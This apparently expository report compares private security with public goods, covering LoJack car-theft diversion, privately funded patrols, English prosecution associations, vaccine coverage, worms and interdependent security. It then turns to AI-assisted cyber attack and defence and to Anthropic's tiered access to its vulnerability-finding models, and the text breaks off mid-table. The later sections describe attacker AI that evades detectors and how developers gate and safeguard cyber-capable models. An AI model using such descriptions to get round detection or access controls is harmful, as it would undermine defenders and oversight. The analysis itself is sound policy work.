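*Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) used insurers' records of individual thefts from 1999 to 2004. It compared each group of cars with its own past, after adjusting for state trends, the age of the cars and the number on the road. It did not compare states with LoJack to states without it, a common way to measure a policy's effect, because any thefts diverted to a neighbouring state would have raised that state's figures and made LoJack look more effective than it was.

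Theft risk fell by 48% for cars protected by LoJack. It rose by 52% for the same models in states without LoJack, and by 156% in the nearest of those states. There were 119 fewer thefts a year among protected cars and 22 more among the same models in states without LoJack, so about 18% of the prevented thefts moved to those states. Gonzalez-Navarro found no clear increase for other models, probably because thieves were supplying a market for parts, and parts from other models were no substitute.

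If the same share of attacks moved among the thousand targets, 9 of the 50 attacks on the protected half would move to the unprotected half and 41 would not happen. The risk to the unprotected would rise from 10% to 11.8%, while total losses would fall from $1 million to $590,000. Visible protection can therefore greatly reduce total losses and still harm the people who don't have it.

The 18% figure leaves out thefts diverted to other models, so it is less certain than it looks. In states without LoJack, thefts of other models rose by an estimated 42 a year, with a standard error of 49. This estimate is consistent with no change, but also with an increase larger than the 119 thefts prevented. Theft convictions also rose by about 10% in the LoJack states, although chance could explain this. Some car thieves may have turned to other kinds of theft, or the police may have caught more car thieves.

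Ford's free recovery service lasted one year, and only 60% of owners then paid to continue it. The reduction in theft risk fell only from 51% in a car's first year to 44% in its second. Thieves couldn't tell whether the owner of a two-year-old Windstar had renewed, so owners who had stopped paying probably kept most of the benefit.

### Patrols and business districts

Private security is more often a guard or a patrol, which is easy to see. In 2008 the United States had more than a million security guards and just over 800,000 police officers, according to *The Role of Private Action in Controlling Crime* (Cook and MacDonald, 2011). The paper cites a review by Guerette and Bowers of 102 evaluations of measures that make crime harder in a particular place, such as locks, cameras and guards. Crime was about as likely to fall in the surrounding area as to move there, and where it did move, the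 increase was usually smaller than the reduction in the protected place. The Mexican result fits this pattern.

The University of Pennsylvania pays for its own police force to patrol part of Philadelphia in addition to the city's police. *The Effect of Private Police on Crime* (MacDonald, Klick and Grunwald, 2016), one of the better-designed studies of privately funded patrols, compares blocks on either side of the patrol boundary. The university drew the boundary more or less arbitrarily, so the blocks should otherwise have been similar. The paper estimates that the extra police reduced crime by 43–73%.

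This design gives good evidence that patrolled blocks became safer than their neighbours, but a comparison across a boundary can't by itself rule out diversion. Suppose two blocks have 100 crimes each, and patrols move 30 crimes from one to the other. The patrolled block then has 70 crimes and its neighbour 130, a difference of 46%, although the total hasn't changed.

Private policing may also take time to affect crime. In *The Short- and Long-Run Effects of Private Law Enforcement*, Heaton, Hunt and colleagues (2016) studied a university police force that had expanded its territory. They found no immediate change in crime but large differences at the boundary later on, particularly in violent crime, which they attribute to a delayed effect. A city that judged such a patrol after a few months might wrongly cancel it.

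Cook and MacDonald also studied business improvement districts in Los Angeles. Property owners in a neighbourhood can petition to form one of these non-profit organisations, which pay for local services, including security. The organisation can then tax every owner in the district, including those who didn't sign the petition, much like a compulsory fire fee. Cook and MacDonald estimate that the districts' security spending brought social benefits worth about twenty times its cost.

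Burglar alarms are much less impressive. *Alarming Behavior*, Collett-Schmitt's dissertation on home alarms, argues that an alarm advertised with a sign protects its owner but raises the risk for homes without one. Alarms also use up police time. At least 94% of alarm calls are false, and Cook and MacDonald cite an estimate that American police answered 36 million false alarms in 2000 at a cost of $1.8 billion. Taxpayers without alarms helped pay that cost, which was about $50 per call.

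### England's associations for the prosecution of felons

Before professional police covered all of England, most victims of crime had to prosecute the offender themselves. A victim had to find witnesses, take the suspect before a magistrate and perhaps hire a lawyer. *Prosecution Associations in Industrial Revolution England* (Koyama 2012) gives the cost of prosecuting a man named Thomas Mills in 1829 as £6 6s. 8d. That was about 69 days' pay for a farm labourer, and the case was comparatively cheap. Many victims let the matter drop or settled privately, which left the thief free to rob someone else.

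Property owners responded by forming clubs to share the cost. As many as four thousand of these associations may have existed between 1750 and 1850. Members paid an annual fee, often on a scale that rose with the size of their property. One Yorkshire association charged at least £1 1s. to members with more than 100 acres and 10s. 6d. to smaller landowners. In return, the association helped pay for prosecutions, advertised stolen property, offered rewards and usually held an annual dinner. After someone stole a wagon horse in Leicestershire in August 1832, its owner and the local association each offered five guineas for evidence leading to a conviction. They promised both rewards, and help in getting a pardon, to any thief who informed on an accomplice.

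The associations cared more about convicting thieves than recovering stolen property. The Tanworth association, for example, expelled members who made a deal with a thief. This focus on convictions is the main reason non-members benefited, because a thief who was imprisoned or transported to Australia couldn't rob anyone in the parish. More than twenty associations also offered to prosecute for poor non-members. Koyama notes that there is little evidence they did so, although one Norfolk association spent over £12 prosecuting a man who had stolen two donkeys from two poor villagers.

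Outsiders could also be worse off if thieves learned who belonged. From the 1790s, associations began publishing their membership lists in newspapers, which worked much like Shavell's window sticker. Koyama thinks diversion to non-members nearby was unlikely, because a thief would have had to read the list and know whose property was whose. This argument is less convincing for villages than for towns. Most associations covered a radius of only two to six miles and set out to catch local criminals, who could easily have known which farmers belonged. Koyama also argues that neighbours at risk of diversion could join, but that didn't help people who couldn't afford the fee.

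Some associations went further and paid for patrols. The association at Barnet, north of London, patrolled a circuit of eight or nine miles. It prosecuted 22 cases in its first year and only two in 1828, which contemporaries took as a sign of success. A parliamentary committee asked the association's secretary whether the patrol was simply driving thieves into the neighbouring parishes. The association persuaded most Barnet residents to subscribe, but free-riding still limited its growth. One parish wanted to join but couldn't because Little Berkhamstead, the parish in between, refused to pay and would have been patrolled for free.

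At Hammersmith, the 183 members of an association raised almost £99 for a watch of fifteen men, then paid less regularly once robberies fell. The association cut the watch to eight men by 1815 and dissolved in 1818, and its successor lasted a year. Elsewhere, farmers complained that a few large subscribers had moved the watchmen from the public road to their own private grounds, leaving everyone else's property unguarded.

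Public police replaced the associations, but Koyama does not think this was because the associations had failed. London got its Metropolitan Police in 1829, and counties could set up forces from 1839 and had to from 1856. Rural landowners had long resisted a state police force because they feared the power it would give the government, but in the 1830s they came to fear revolution more. Once taxpayers were funding a police force, people had less reason to subscribe to an association. The one in Clapham disappeared a year after the Metropolitan Police arrived. Rural associations lasted longer, but from the 1870s the police also took over more of the prosecutions, and the associations that survived into the twentieth century were mainly dining and social clubs.

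No one knows how much crime the associations prevented, because England has no reliable count of convictions before 1805 and no estimates of offences before the middle of the century. In a companion paper, *The law & economics of private prosecutions in industrial revolution England* (2014), Koyama calls them partially successful, and the evidence would not support a stronger claim. The associations seem to have worked best in small communities where neighbours would notice who hadn't paid.

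### Bono's model of AI and cyber defence

*The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) applies similar reasoning to attackers and defenders who both use AI. In Bono's model, an attacker's AI makes attacks more powerful and existing defences less effective, for example by finding ways to evade a detector. The more a defender has invested in defences, the more the attacker gains from undermining them.

Bono compares the two sides with a ratio, R, of how much one more unit of the attacker's AI raises the chance of a breach to how much one more unit of the defender's AI lowers it. Defence has the advantage when R is below 1. For an organisation with N possible points of entry, such as email, cloud accounts and laptops, the ratio at the start of the arms race is

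R₀ = α·N^ρ / (δ₀·s·[1 + γ(N − 1)]).

Here α measures how effective the attacker's AI is, δ₀ how effective the defender's is, and s how much information the defender can process. The value of ρ is 1 if each new entry point spreads the defender's attention more thinly, and 0 if it doesn't. The most important term is γ, which measures how much a warning sign at one entry point helps detect an attack at another. An unusual login and a new rule that forwards email to an outside address might each look harmless, but together they suggest that someone has taken over the account.

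Suppose α/(δ₀·s) is 0.5 and ρ is 1. With one point of entry, R₀ is 0.5, so defence has the advantage. With ten points of entry and no sharing of signals, R₀ rises to 5. A little sharing (γ = 0.1) lowers it to 2.6, and full sharing returns it to 0.5. These numbers are illustrative, since Bono doesn't estimate the values from data, but they show how much the conclusion depends on sharing signals.

The model has one attacker and one defender. Bono then considers many defenders and assumes that the attacker picks the one with the highest expected value, meaning the chance of success times the value of what the attacker could take. Suppose a break-in at a bank is worth $10 million to an attacker and has a 1% chance of success, while one at a water utility is worth $200,000 and has a 30% chance. The expected values are $100,000 and $60,000, so the attacker chooses the bank. If the bank spends enough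 to cut the chance to 0.5%, the expected value of attacking it falls to $50,000, and the attacker turns to the utility, whose defences have not changed.

Bono concludes that organisations buy too much private defence, because part of what they pay for is sending attackers elsewhere. They also contribute too little to detection that pools signals from many organisations, which is a public good. Bono acknowledges that these conclusions extend the model by economic argument and were not derived for many defenders.

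The conclusion about private defence depends on attackers always finding another target worth attacking. If all the likely targets improve their defences, attacking may stop being worthwhile, and some attackers will give up. The single-defender model itself includes cases where strong defence makes investing in AI unprofitable for the attacker. In Mexico, most of the prevented thefts did not reappear among the same vehicle models elsewhere, so Bono is probably too pessimistic in calling private defence a zero-sum game.

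The argument about pooled detection is stronger, and it resembles the explanation for LoJack's success. Suppose an attacker uses the same tools against 50 organisations, and 3% of organisations would detect and report them. By the same arithmetic as for the chop shops, there is a 78% chance of at least one report, which could expose the tools everywhere. But if a security company shares the report only with its own customers, the attacker can keep using the tools on everyone else.

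### What attackers can see, and whether they choose

Some AI defences are obvious to attackers, while others are almost invisible. A filter in front of a website is fairly easy to notice because it blocks the attacker's requests. Software versions are often visible from outside too, which is how security firms counted the servers still exposed to the PHP flaws. Monitoring inside a network is harder to see, since an intruder may learn of it only after getting in. If a company uses AI to find and fix flaws in its own code, an attacker sees only code in which flaws are harder to find. By Shavell's reasoning, companies acting alone would spend too little on the less visible defences.

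Criminals may discover who has hidden defences. Fraudsters who try hundreds of stolen accounts at several banks soon learn which banks stop their payments, even though they can't see the software that does it. AI makes this testing easier. Security companies also often name their customers in advertisements, much as the prosecution associations did.

Private security diverts attacks only if attackers choose among targets, and in software they often don't need to. Unlike a burglar, who can break into only one house at a time, an automated attack can try every website that runs PHP. Many of the attempts to exploit PHP2Shell hit bait servers that held nothing of value, so the attackers were not choosing targets carefully. In this kind of attack, a bank's defences don't increase attempts on the water utility, which would have been a target anyway. They don't reduce those attempts much either,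 because each additional one takes almost no effort.

Attackers' choices probably matter more after the first break-in, when someone has to decide which of the compromised networks to explore, what to steal and how large a ransom to demand. If skilled people do this work, their time is limited, and a well-defended bank may lead them to spend more of it on the utility. As AI agents take over more of these steps, attackers will have less need to choose, so diversion should matter less. Deterrence should also weaken. In Shavell's model, thieves keep stealing until the effort of one more theft equals what they can take, so if AI reduces the effort, they will continue even when each attack brings in less.

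A rise in attacks on small organisations would therefore not prove diversion. The intrusion at the Colorado electric cooperative could have come from criminals turned away by better-defended companies, or from criminals who attack organisations indiscriminately. To tell the difference, researchers would need data like the Mexican data, in which a group of organisations gained protection on a known date and attacks were recorded before and after that date on similar organisations that did not.

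## Vaccines and protection that depends on how many people have it

A child vaccinated against measles is less likely to catch it and pass it to a baby too young for the vaccine. One person's vaccination can therefore make unvaccinated people safer, whereas a visible burglar alarm may send the burglar next door. How much people without protection benefit depends on coverage, the share of people who have it. When people buy protection individually, coverage tends to stay too low to end an outbreak.

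### The coverage needed to stop an outbreak

Epidemiologists measure how easily a disease spreads with R, the average number of people whom one case infects when nobody has protection. If R is 4, one case leads to 4 more, then 16, then 64. If a share c of people have protection, that share of the infections never happens, and each case causes R(1 − c) more. The outbreak shrinks when this number is below 1, which means that

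c > 1 − 1/R.

If each case would cause four more in an unvaccinated population (R = 4), coverage has to exceed 75% for outbreaks to shrink. If only 40% of people buy the vaccine, each case causes 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 more, and the outbreak grows. At 80% coverage, each case causes 0.8 more, so an outbreak that starts with one imported case dies out after an average of five cases, including the first.

The formula assumes that protection always works and that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. If a vaccine works in 90% of the people who get it, coverage has to reach 83% instead of 75%. If it works in only 70%, each case would still cause an average of 1.2 new cases even if everyone were vaccinated.

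Uneven mixing can matter just as much. Suppose two towns are the same size and their residents never meet. Everyone in the first town has the vaccine, and 60% of people in the second do. Average coverage is 80%, which is above the threshold, but each case in the second town still causes 1.6 more. People who can't afford a product often live near each other, so the disease can still spread in some places even when the national average is good.

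Coverage below the threshold helps people who aren't covered, though not much at first. The table uses the standard model of an outbreak with R = 4, in which people who recover become immune and the outbreak continues until it dies out.

| Coverage | New cases caused by each early case | Chance that an unprotected person catches the disease |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0 | 98% |
| 40% | 2.4 | 88% |
| 60% | 1.6 | 64% |
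| 70% | 1.2 | 31% |
| 75% or more | 1.0 or less | Close to 0% |

Raising coverage from 0 to 40% lowers an unprotected person's risk by 10 percentage points, and raising it from 40% to 75% removes nearly all the remaining risk. LoJack, by contrast, reduced car theft even when very few cars had it.

### Why buyers stop short

Suppose catching the disease costs a person $100 on average and the vaccine costs $50. People will buy the vaccine as long as their chance of infection without it is above 50%. That chance is 88% when 40% of people are vaccinated, and it falls to 50% at about 65% coverage, where sales stop. If the price drops to $10, coverage reaches about 74%, still short of the 75% threshold. At any price above zero, sales stop before coverage reaches the threshold, because people won't pay to avoid a risk that other people's vaccinations have already removed.

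Geoffard and Philipson (1995) developed this argument in *Disease Eradication*, published in the *American Economic Review* in 1997. The argument also implies a problem for governments, because when a public programme vaccinates some people, the disease becomes rarer and the others have less reason to get vaccinated.

If vaccination stops at 65% of the population, about 17% of the population still catches the disease. Vaccinating roughly another 10% would prevent nearly all of those infections. Each extra dose would cost $50 and prevent about 1.8 infections, a benefit worth $179. But the person receiving the dose gets no more than $50 of that benefit, so they won't pay for it.

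The argument depends on people judging their risk correctly and caring only about themselves. But some people buy a vaccine to protect a grandparent or because their employer requires it. If a vaccine goes on sale in the middle of an outbreak, people who are already ill keep everyone else's risk above zero, so even the last buyer may be willing to pay something. A government can also do some good by reducing the number of cases, even if it doesn't eradicate the disease.

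### What small charges did in Kenya

The obvious remedy is to subsidise the product, and the remaining question is whether to make it free. Supporters of a small charge say it avoids waste, because people are more likely to use something they have paid for. They also say it directs the product to those who need it most, because those people will pay. Two randomised trials in western Kenya tested both claims.

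In *Free Distribution or Cost-Sharing?*, Cohen and Dupas (2010) studied insecticide-treated bed nets, which kill mosquitoes and so reduce malaria among neighbours as well as users. An earlier trial in the region had found that households up to 300 metres from villages with free nets benefited as much as households in those villages. Cohen and Dupas randomly assigned prices across 20 clinics for pregnant women. Five clinics gave the nets away, five charged 10 Kenyan shillings ($0.15), three charged 20 ($0.30), three charged 40 ($0.60, a tenth of what a net cost), and four served as a comparison group.

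At the free clinics, 99% of women took a net, compared with about 92% where nets cost $0.15, 82% at $0.30 and 41% at $0.60. At $0.75, the usual price at clinics in the area, demand would have been 75% lower than for free nets, according to *Free Distribution or Cost Sharing?*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs trials of anti-poverty programmes. J-PAL adds that this and similar studies helped persuade policymakers to reduce such fees.

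Interviewers visited 226 of the women at home without warning to check whether the nets were being used. They found 57% of the nets hanging up, with no clear relation between price and use. The trial also tested whether paying makes people value a net more. Some women who had already put their money on the counter drew an envelope that could cut the price, sometimes to zero. Those who ended up paying were no more likely to use the net than those who got it free. Most of the evidence of misuse came from the clinics that charged. Four of those eleven clinics sold some nets to people outside the programme, and none of the free clinics did anything similar.

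Cohen and Dupas also give a formula for how much waste should reduce a subsidy. Let k be the benefit to other people of one net in use, H the number of nets in use, and N the number lying unused. The best subsidy per net is

T = k · (dH/dT) / (d(H + N)/dT).

The fraction is the share of the extra nets that people hang up, so if they hang up half, the subsidy should be half the benefit to others. For a price cut from $0.60 to zero, the trial's estimate was 0.95. At that rate, a net that brings neighbours $10 of benefit should get a subsidy of about $9.50. The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.58 to 1.31, because so few women bought nets at the highest price.

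Charging for nets also did not direct them to the women who needed them most. Blood tests for anaemia, a common sign of repeated malaria, showed that women who paid were no sicker than the average patient. At the free clinics, 65% of patients used a net from the programme, compared with 15% at the $0.60 clinics. Researchers think at least 50% of people in an area must be covered for the whole community to benefit strongly, but the trial covered only pregnant women.

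Kremer and Miguel (2007), in *The Illusion of Sustainability*, found that charging reduced take-up even more sharply for pills that kill intestinal worms. Fifty schools had given the pills free for two or three years. In 2001, 25 of them, chosen at random, began charging families an average of about $0.30 per child, a fifth of the cost. Take-up was 75% where the pills stayed free and 19% where families paid. The size of the charge hardly mattered, and children with worms were no more likely to pay than children without them.

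One reason for low demand for the pills is that most of the benefit goes to other people. Kremer and Miguel had earlier estimated this share at three quarters, though other researchers have disputed the size of the benefit to others. Telling families about the pills did not raise demand. Parents with more friends at schools that had started treatment early were less likely to have their own children treated, perhaps because they had learned how little of the benefit went to their own family.

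Charging can still look sensible to whoever runs the programme, because the same budget treats more pupils. With $10,000, it could treat about 6,770 pupils free, or 7,280 if families paid part of the cost. Families would pay about $2,180 in total, or about $4.26 for each of the 510 extra treatments, nearly three times the $1.48 the programme would spend to treat another child free. The charging programme would also have to visit about four times as many schools to find that many paying families, and the low coverage in each school would lose much of the benefit to others.

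It is unclear from the trials why people refused to pay. Cohen and Dupas suspect that many women wanted a net but had no cash to spare, while Kremer and Miguel think families put little value on deworming. A loan or payment by instalments could help someone short of cash, but not someone who gains little from the purchase. The reason also affects how far the results apply elsewhere. Kremer and Miguel cite a large American experiment in which a 10% rise in the price of medical care reduced its use by only about 2%. Companies buying security may respond more like those American patients than like farming families in Kenya, although a small utility with no security budget might not.

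### Who got COVID-19 vaccines first

When supply is short, countries compete for doses much as households do, but with larger differences in what they can pay. The first COVID-19 vaccination outside a trial took place on 8 December 2020. A year later, 69% of people in high-income countries had received a full course, compared with 50% in upper-middle-income countries, 30% in lower-middle-income countries and less than 4% in low-income countries (data in Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022, *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*).

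COVAX, an international scheme for buying and sharing the vaccines, aimed to cover 20% of people in poorer countries by the end of 2021. The World Health Organization (WHO) set a target of 40% for every country. As of 8 December, 41 countries were below the 20% target and 96 were below the 40% target. Watson and colleagues blame this on richer countries obtaining a larger share of the supply, manufacturers not meeting their contracts with COVAX, and some doses arriving unpredictably and close to their expiry dates. Some people also refused vaccination.

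The shortage continued into 2022. By the end of June, WHO's African region had received 625 million doses, about two thirds of them through COVAX, but this was only 40% of what it needed to vaccinate 70% of its people (*COVID-19 Vaccines*). The article argues that COVAX could have prevented hoarding by rich countries if it had invested more in vaccine development early on.

Watson and colleagues modeled 185 countries and territories and estimated that COVID-19 vaccines prevented about 19.8 million deaths in their first year. They estimated that meeting COVAX's coverage target would have prevented another 156,900 deaths, and that meeting WHO's target instead would have prevented another 599,300. Meeting WHO's target would have increased the number of lives saved by only 3% worldwide, but would have more than doubled it in low-income countries.

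These estimates add doses in the countries that fell short without taking any from other countries, so they measure the benefit of more vaccine, not of sharing the same amount differently. They also assume that governments and the public would have behaved the same way with or without vaccines. Watson and colleagues acknowledge that this is unlikely, because many governments relaxed restrictions once coverage was high.

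About 79% of the deaths prevented were prevented by the person's own vaccination, and the rest by reduced spread and less crowded hospitals. Who got the first doses therefore mattered a great deal, even when coverage was far too low to stop transmission. A country that could vaccinate only 20% of its people could still protect its elderly.

### Paying producers to serve poor buyers

An advance market commitment is meant to prevent vaccine shortages. A company that builds a factory for a vaccine used mainly in poor countries may not recover its investment, because once the factory exists, aid agencies can bargain the price down to little more than the cost of making each dose. Expecting this, the company may build a small factory or none. In an advance market commitment, donors sign a binding promise to pay more for early doses, and in return the company agrees to keep supplying the vaccine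 at a low price afterwards.

*Advance Market Commitments* (2020), by Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder, reviews the first large trial of the idea. In 2009 donors promised a $1.5 billion fund for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia. A company could charge at most $3.50 a dose, and the fund added another $3.50 on roughly the first fifth of the doses. For example, a company that agreed to supply 30 million doses a year for ten years could receive $225 million from the fund. It would earn $7 on each of the first 64 million doses and $3.50 on each of the other 236 million, an average of $4.25. The company received the extra money only when countries ordered its vaccine, so donors didn't pay for a product that nobody wanted.

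The programme helped vaccinate more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. Some of those children would have been vaccinated anyway, because two of the vaccines were close to approval when the programme began.

COVAX used the same name for its fund for poorer countries, but it faced a different problem. Companies had plenty of reason to make COVID-19 vaccines, and rich countries had already ordered much of what the factories could produce. A guaranteed price does not get a buyer doses any sooner. For that, the buyer has to sign a contract reserving part of the factory's output before others have taken it.

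### Worms and shared suppliers

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another without anyone opening a file. The formula for disease applies to it fairly directly, with R as the number of machines that each infected machine would infect and c as the share of machines with the patch. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm spread around the world through a flaw in Windows. Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier, but for the older Windows XP, only customers paying for extended support could get it. Each patched computer left the worm with one fewer machine to spread from.

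The share of machines that must be patched to stop a worm can be much higher than the share of people who must be vaccinated to stop a disease, because a worm can try thousands of addresses in a minute, far more than the number of people someone meets in a day. If each infected machine would infect 1,000 others before someone disconnected it if no machines were patched, more than 99.9% of machines would have to be patched. Patching alone is unlikely to reach that level, so stopping a fast worm also requires reducing the number of machines each infected one can infect, for example by blocking the connections the worm uses.

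In many attacks, including the attempts to exploit PHP2Shell, the attacker goes to each target directly, so the attack doesn't spread from machine to machine. Patching a machine protects other organisations only if that machine could otherwise have passed the attack on.

Attacks often spread through shared suppliers. In 2017 attackers hid destructive malware, later called NotPetya, in an update to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian tax program. It spread from the program's users to companies in many countries. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) cites research showing that the damage then spread along supply chains to firms the malware had never reached. It also cites an estimate that an attack on the five most active American banks would affect about a third of the country's wholesale payment network by value.

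### When one company's security depends on another's

Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal analysed such connections in *Interdependent Security* (2003). One of their examples was an airline that checks its own passengers' bags but not those transferred from other airlines. Suppose two companies connect their networks, and a serious break-in would close either company at a cost of L = $1 million. A company without security has a 20% chance (p) of a break-in from outside. If its partner has no security, there is also a 30% chance (q) that an intruder gets in through the partner. Security costs $170,000 and stops only the break-ins from outside.

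If the partner is secure, buying security saves pL = $200,000, which is more than its $170,000 price. If the partner isn't, it saves only p(1 − q)L = $140,000, because there is a 30% chance that an intruder would close the company anyway. Each company therefore buys if it expects the other to buy, and otherwise doesn't. Each spends $170,000 if both buy, but expects to lose $440,000 if neither does.

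If one company commits to buying security, the other therefore has a reason to follow, and in a larger group a few early buyers may be enough to bring in everyone else. This result depends on a company being able to fail only once, like an airliner destroyed by a bomb. A company that survives break-ins can suffer one from outside and another through its partner. Its own security then saves it $200,000 whatever the partner does, so it would buy in either case.

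Nagaraj and Lee, economists at the US Federal Reserve, reach a less hopeful conclusion in a model of banks and other institutions whose AI agents depend on shared systems. Each institution chooses c, the share of dangerous access that it removes in advance, for example by denying an agent permission to make large payments. A break-in at one institution can spread to others. Acting alone, institution i chooses

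c = (wλ₀/κ) · M,

while the best choice for all of them together is

c = (wλ₀/κ) · z.

Here w is the loss from a break-in, λ₀ is how often break-ins start at an unprotected institution, and κ measures how quickly the cost of prevention rises. M measures the risk an institution creates for itself, including any that comes back to it through others. Its total reach, z, also includes the risk it creates for everyone else. Each institution falls short by an amount proportional to z − M.

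Suppose a payroll supplier has ten clients, and half of any risk at the supplier passes to each client but none comes back. Then M is 1 and z is 1 + 10 × 0.5 = 6. Let wλ₀ be $1 million a year and κ be $10 million, so that preventing a share c of break-ins costs $5 million × c². The supplier acting alone would prevent 10% of them, at a cost of $50,000. Preventing 60% would be best for all eleven companies together, and would cost $1.8 million. The extra $1.75 million would save the supplier $500,000 and its clients a total of $2.5 million.

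In this model the supplier has no reason to do more when others do more, so early buyers can't prompt the rest to buy. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that the gap closes only if institutions cut the connections between them or a regulator requires a minimum level of prevention, with higher minimums for the best-connected institutions. Clients could also pay for better security in their contracts, an option they don't discuss. In the example, each client could give the supplier $150,000 and still be $100,000 better off. Ten clients might agree to this, but among thousands, each would be tempted to let the others pay.

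The model also holds λ₀ fixed. If attackers turned from a well-protected supplier to a weaker one, this would offset some of the benefit. The paper gives a good reason to expect too little prevention at shared suppliers, but its numbers are illustrative, so it doesn't show how large the shortfall is.

Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004) shows that the best place to spend money on security depends on how people's efforts combine. In the weakest-link case, a group is only as safe as its least careful member. For example, if ten companies have access to the same payment system, an intruder may need to get into only one of them. Suppose nine each have a 99% chance of keeping intruders out this year, and the tenth has a 70% chance. The chance that all ten keep intruders out is 64%. Making the nine completely secure would raise it only to 70%, while bringing the tenth up to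 99% would raise it to 90%. The nine may therefore do better to pay for the tenth company's security than to improve their own.

In Varian's best-shot case, only the greatest effort counts. Finding a flaw in shared software is often like this, because once one researcher has found and reported it, a second discovery adds little. PHP2Shell began as a best-shot case, since a single report was enough for the developers to start work on a patch. Installing the patch was then a weakest-link case wherever several organisations shared a system, because one unpatched server could still let an attacker in.

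### Where computers differ from people

Pathogens adapt to protection too. The delta variant partly escaped immunity from earlier COVID-19 infections and vaccines. Unlike a virus, which changes by chance and selection, attackers can study a defence, plan around it and aim at whatever most people rely on. Nagaraj and Lee also model when a shared system becomes a better target than a single user. Suppose attacking one company costs $100,000 and brings in $200,000, while attacking a supplier costs $5 million, including the risk of punishment, and brings in $50,000 per client. The supplier becomes the better target once it has more than 102 clients. Wide use of one security product could therefore attract attacks on the product itself.

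Dividing a network into ten separate parts works like quarantine. A worm with R = 2 would eventually reach about 80% of the computers on one large network, but only 8% if it started in one of ten isolated parts. But attackers can also start an outbreak in several places at once, and if they got into all ten parts, the worm would again reach about 80%. Nagaraj and Lee therefore recommend that each part have its own passwords and suppliers, so that one stolen login doesn't give access to all of them.

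Software patches cost almost nothing to copy, whereas each dose of vaccine uses materials and factory time that are wasted if the recipient doesn't benefit. Charging for patches is therefore harder to defend than charging for bed nets, and the Kenyan trials found little benefit even in charging for nets.

Installation is often the expensive part of patching. Someone has to find the affected machines, test the update, take services offline and repair whatever breaks. If this takes four hours per organisation at $50 an hour, installing a free patch at 20,000 small organisations costs $4 million. Kremer and Miguel saw something similar with the deworming pills. Even when the pills were free, parents had to go to the school to sign a consent form, and children who lived further away were much less likely to be treated.

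Delaying a patch is also more dangerous than delaying a vaccine. Attackers can learn from a published patch, which puts organisations that haven't installed it at more risk, whereas a vaccine doesn't make unvaccinated people easier to infect. A patch also repairs only the flaws it was written for, so patching has to be repeated, like deworming, which people in the study area needed twice a year because they soon became infected again. If a grant paid a contractor to update the water utility's server only once, the server would be exposed again at the next serious flaw.

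## Selected access to the strongest AI tools for cyber defence

Before anyone can install a patch, someone has to find the flaw and write the repair. In 2026 the best tools for finding flaws are AI models developed by Anthropic and OpenAI, which offer the least restricted versions only to organisations they have chosen or vetted. This gives those organisations a head start on attackers and on other defenders. Whether the other defenders benefit depends on what the chosen organisations repair.

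### Why developers ration the tools

A model that can find a flaw can usually work out how to exploit it. To confirm a suspected flaw is real, the model writes an input that crashes the program or takes control of it. A defender sends that input to the program's maintainers as evidence, but a criminal could use it to attack. The model's developer often can't tell from a request whether it came from a defender or a criminal. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives this overlap as the reason the company's public models block most cyber work, which also stops some honest users.

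Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, made the problem more pressing. Anthropic had not trained it to find flaws, but it was far better at this than earlier models. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) cites tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises. A year earlier, no model could solve any of them. Mythos Preview also completed a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network in three out of ten attempts, although nobody was defending the network.

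Some researchers argue that developers should favour defenders, not just keep dangerous tools from attackers. This policy, called differential access, has three versions, and the choice between them depends mainly on how much harm the model could do.

If a model adds little to what attackers can already do, the developer promotes access, for example by publishing the model, paying for defenders to use it or helping other companies build products on it. With a more dangerous model, the developer manages access by checking who each user is, limiting what different users can ask for and watching for misuse. Managed access costs more to run and reaches fewer defenders, so it makes sense to start with software suppliers and security firms, whose work protects others. For the most dangerous models, the developer denies access by default and makes exceptions for a very small group. In the extreme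 case, only the developer and governments can use the model, but they can still run it for others. They could, for instance, test a hospital's network and send the hospital the results.

The developer also has to judge how much depends on each defender and whether it can keep the tool safe. A large cloud company does well on both. The rural water utility matters a great deal to the people it serves, but an attacker who stole its technician's password might also gain access to the model. Strict access rules therefore tend to exclude the organisations with the weakest defences, unless someone else can use the tools for them. Excluding too many defenders is also risky, because attackers may steal a model, develop their own or download one that is only slightly less capable.

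### Anthropic's programmes

Anthropic's initial approach was close to denial by default. It launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists twelve partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Palo Alto Networks and Anthropic itself. The partners could use Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own and open-source software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and $4 million in cash for groups that secure open-source software. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations, which it did not name.

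On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from over 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including some in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimates in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a major attack on most of these organisations could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had also received access.

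Anthropic has since widened access in stages. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a public model of the same class with safeguards against hacking, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports. On 21 August it began letting customers on its Enterprise plans scan their own code with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, through Claude Security. Customers receive a list of flaws and suggested patches but can't ask the model to write an attack. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this carries much less risk than giving people direct access to the model.

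On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing with an older scheme for vetted security professionals. The combined Cyber Verification Program has three tiers, and existing Glasswing members move into the least restricted one, according to Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026).

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
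| Defense | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, checking suspected flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
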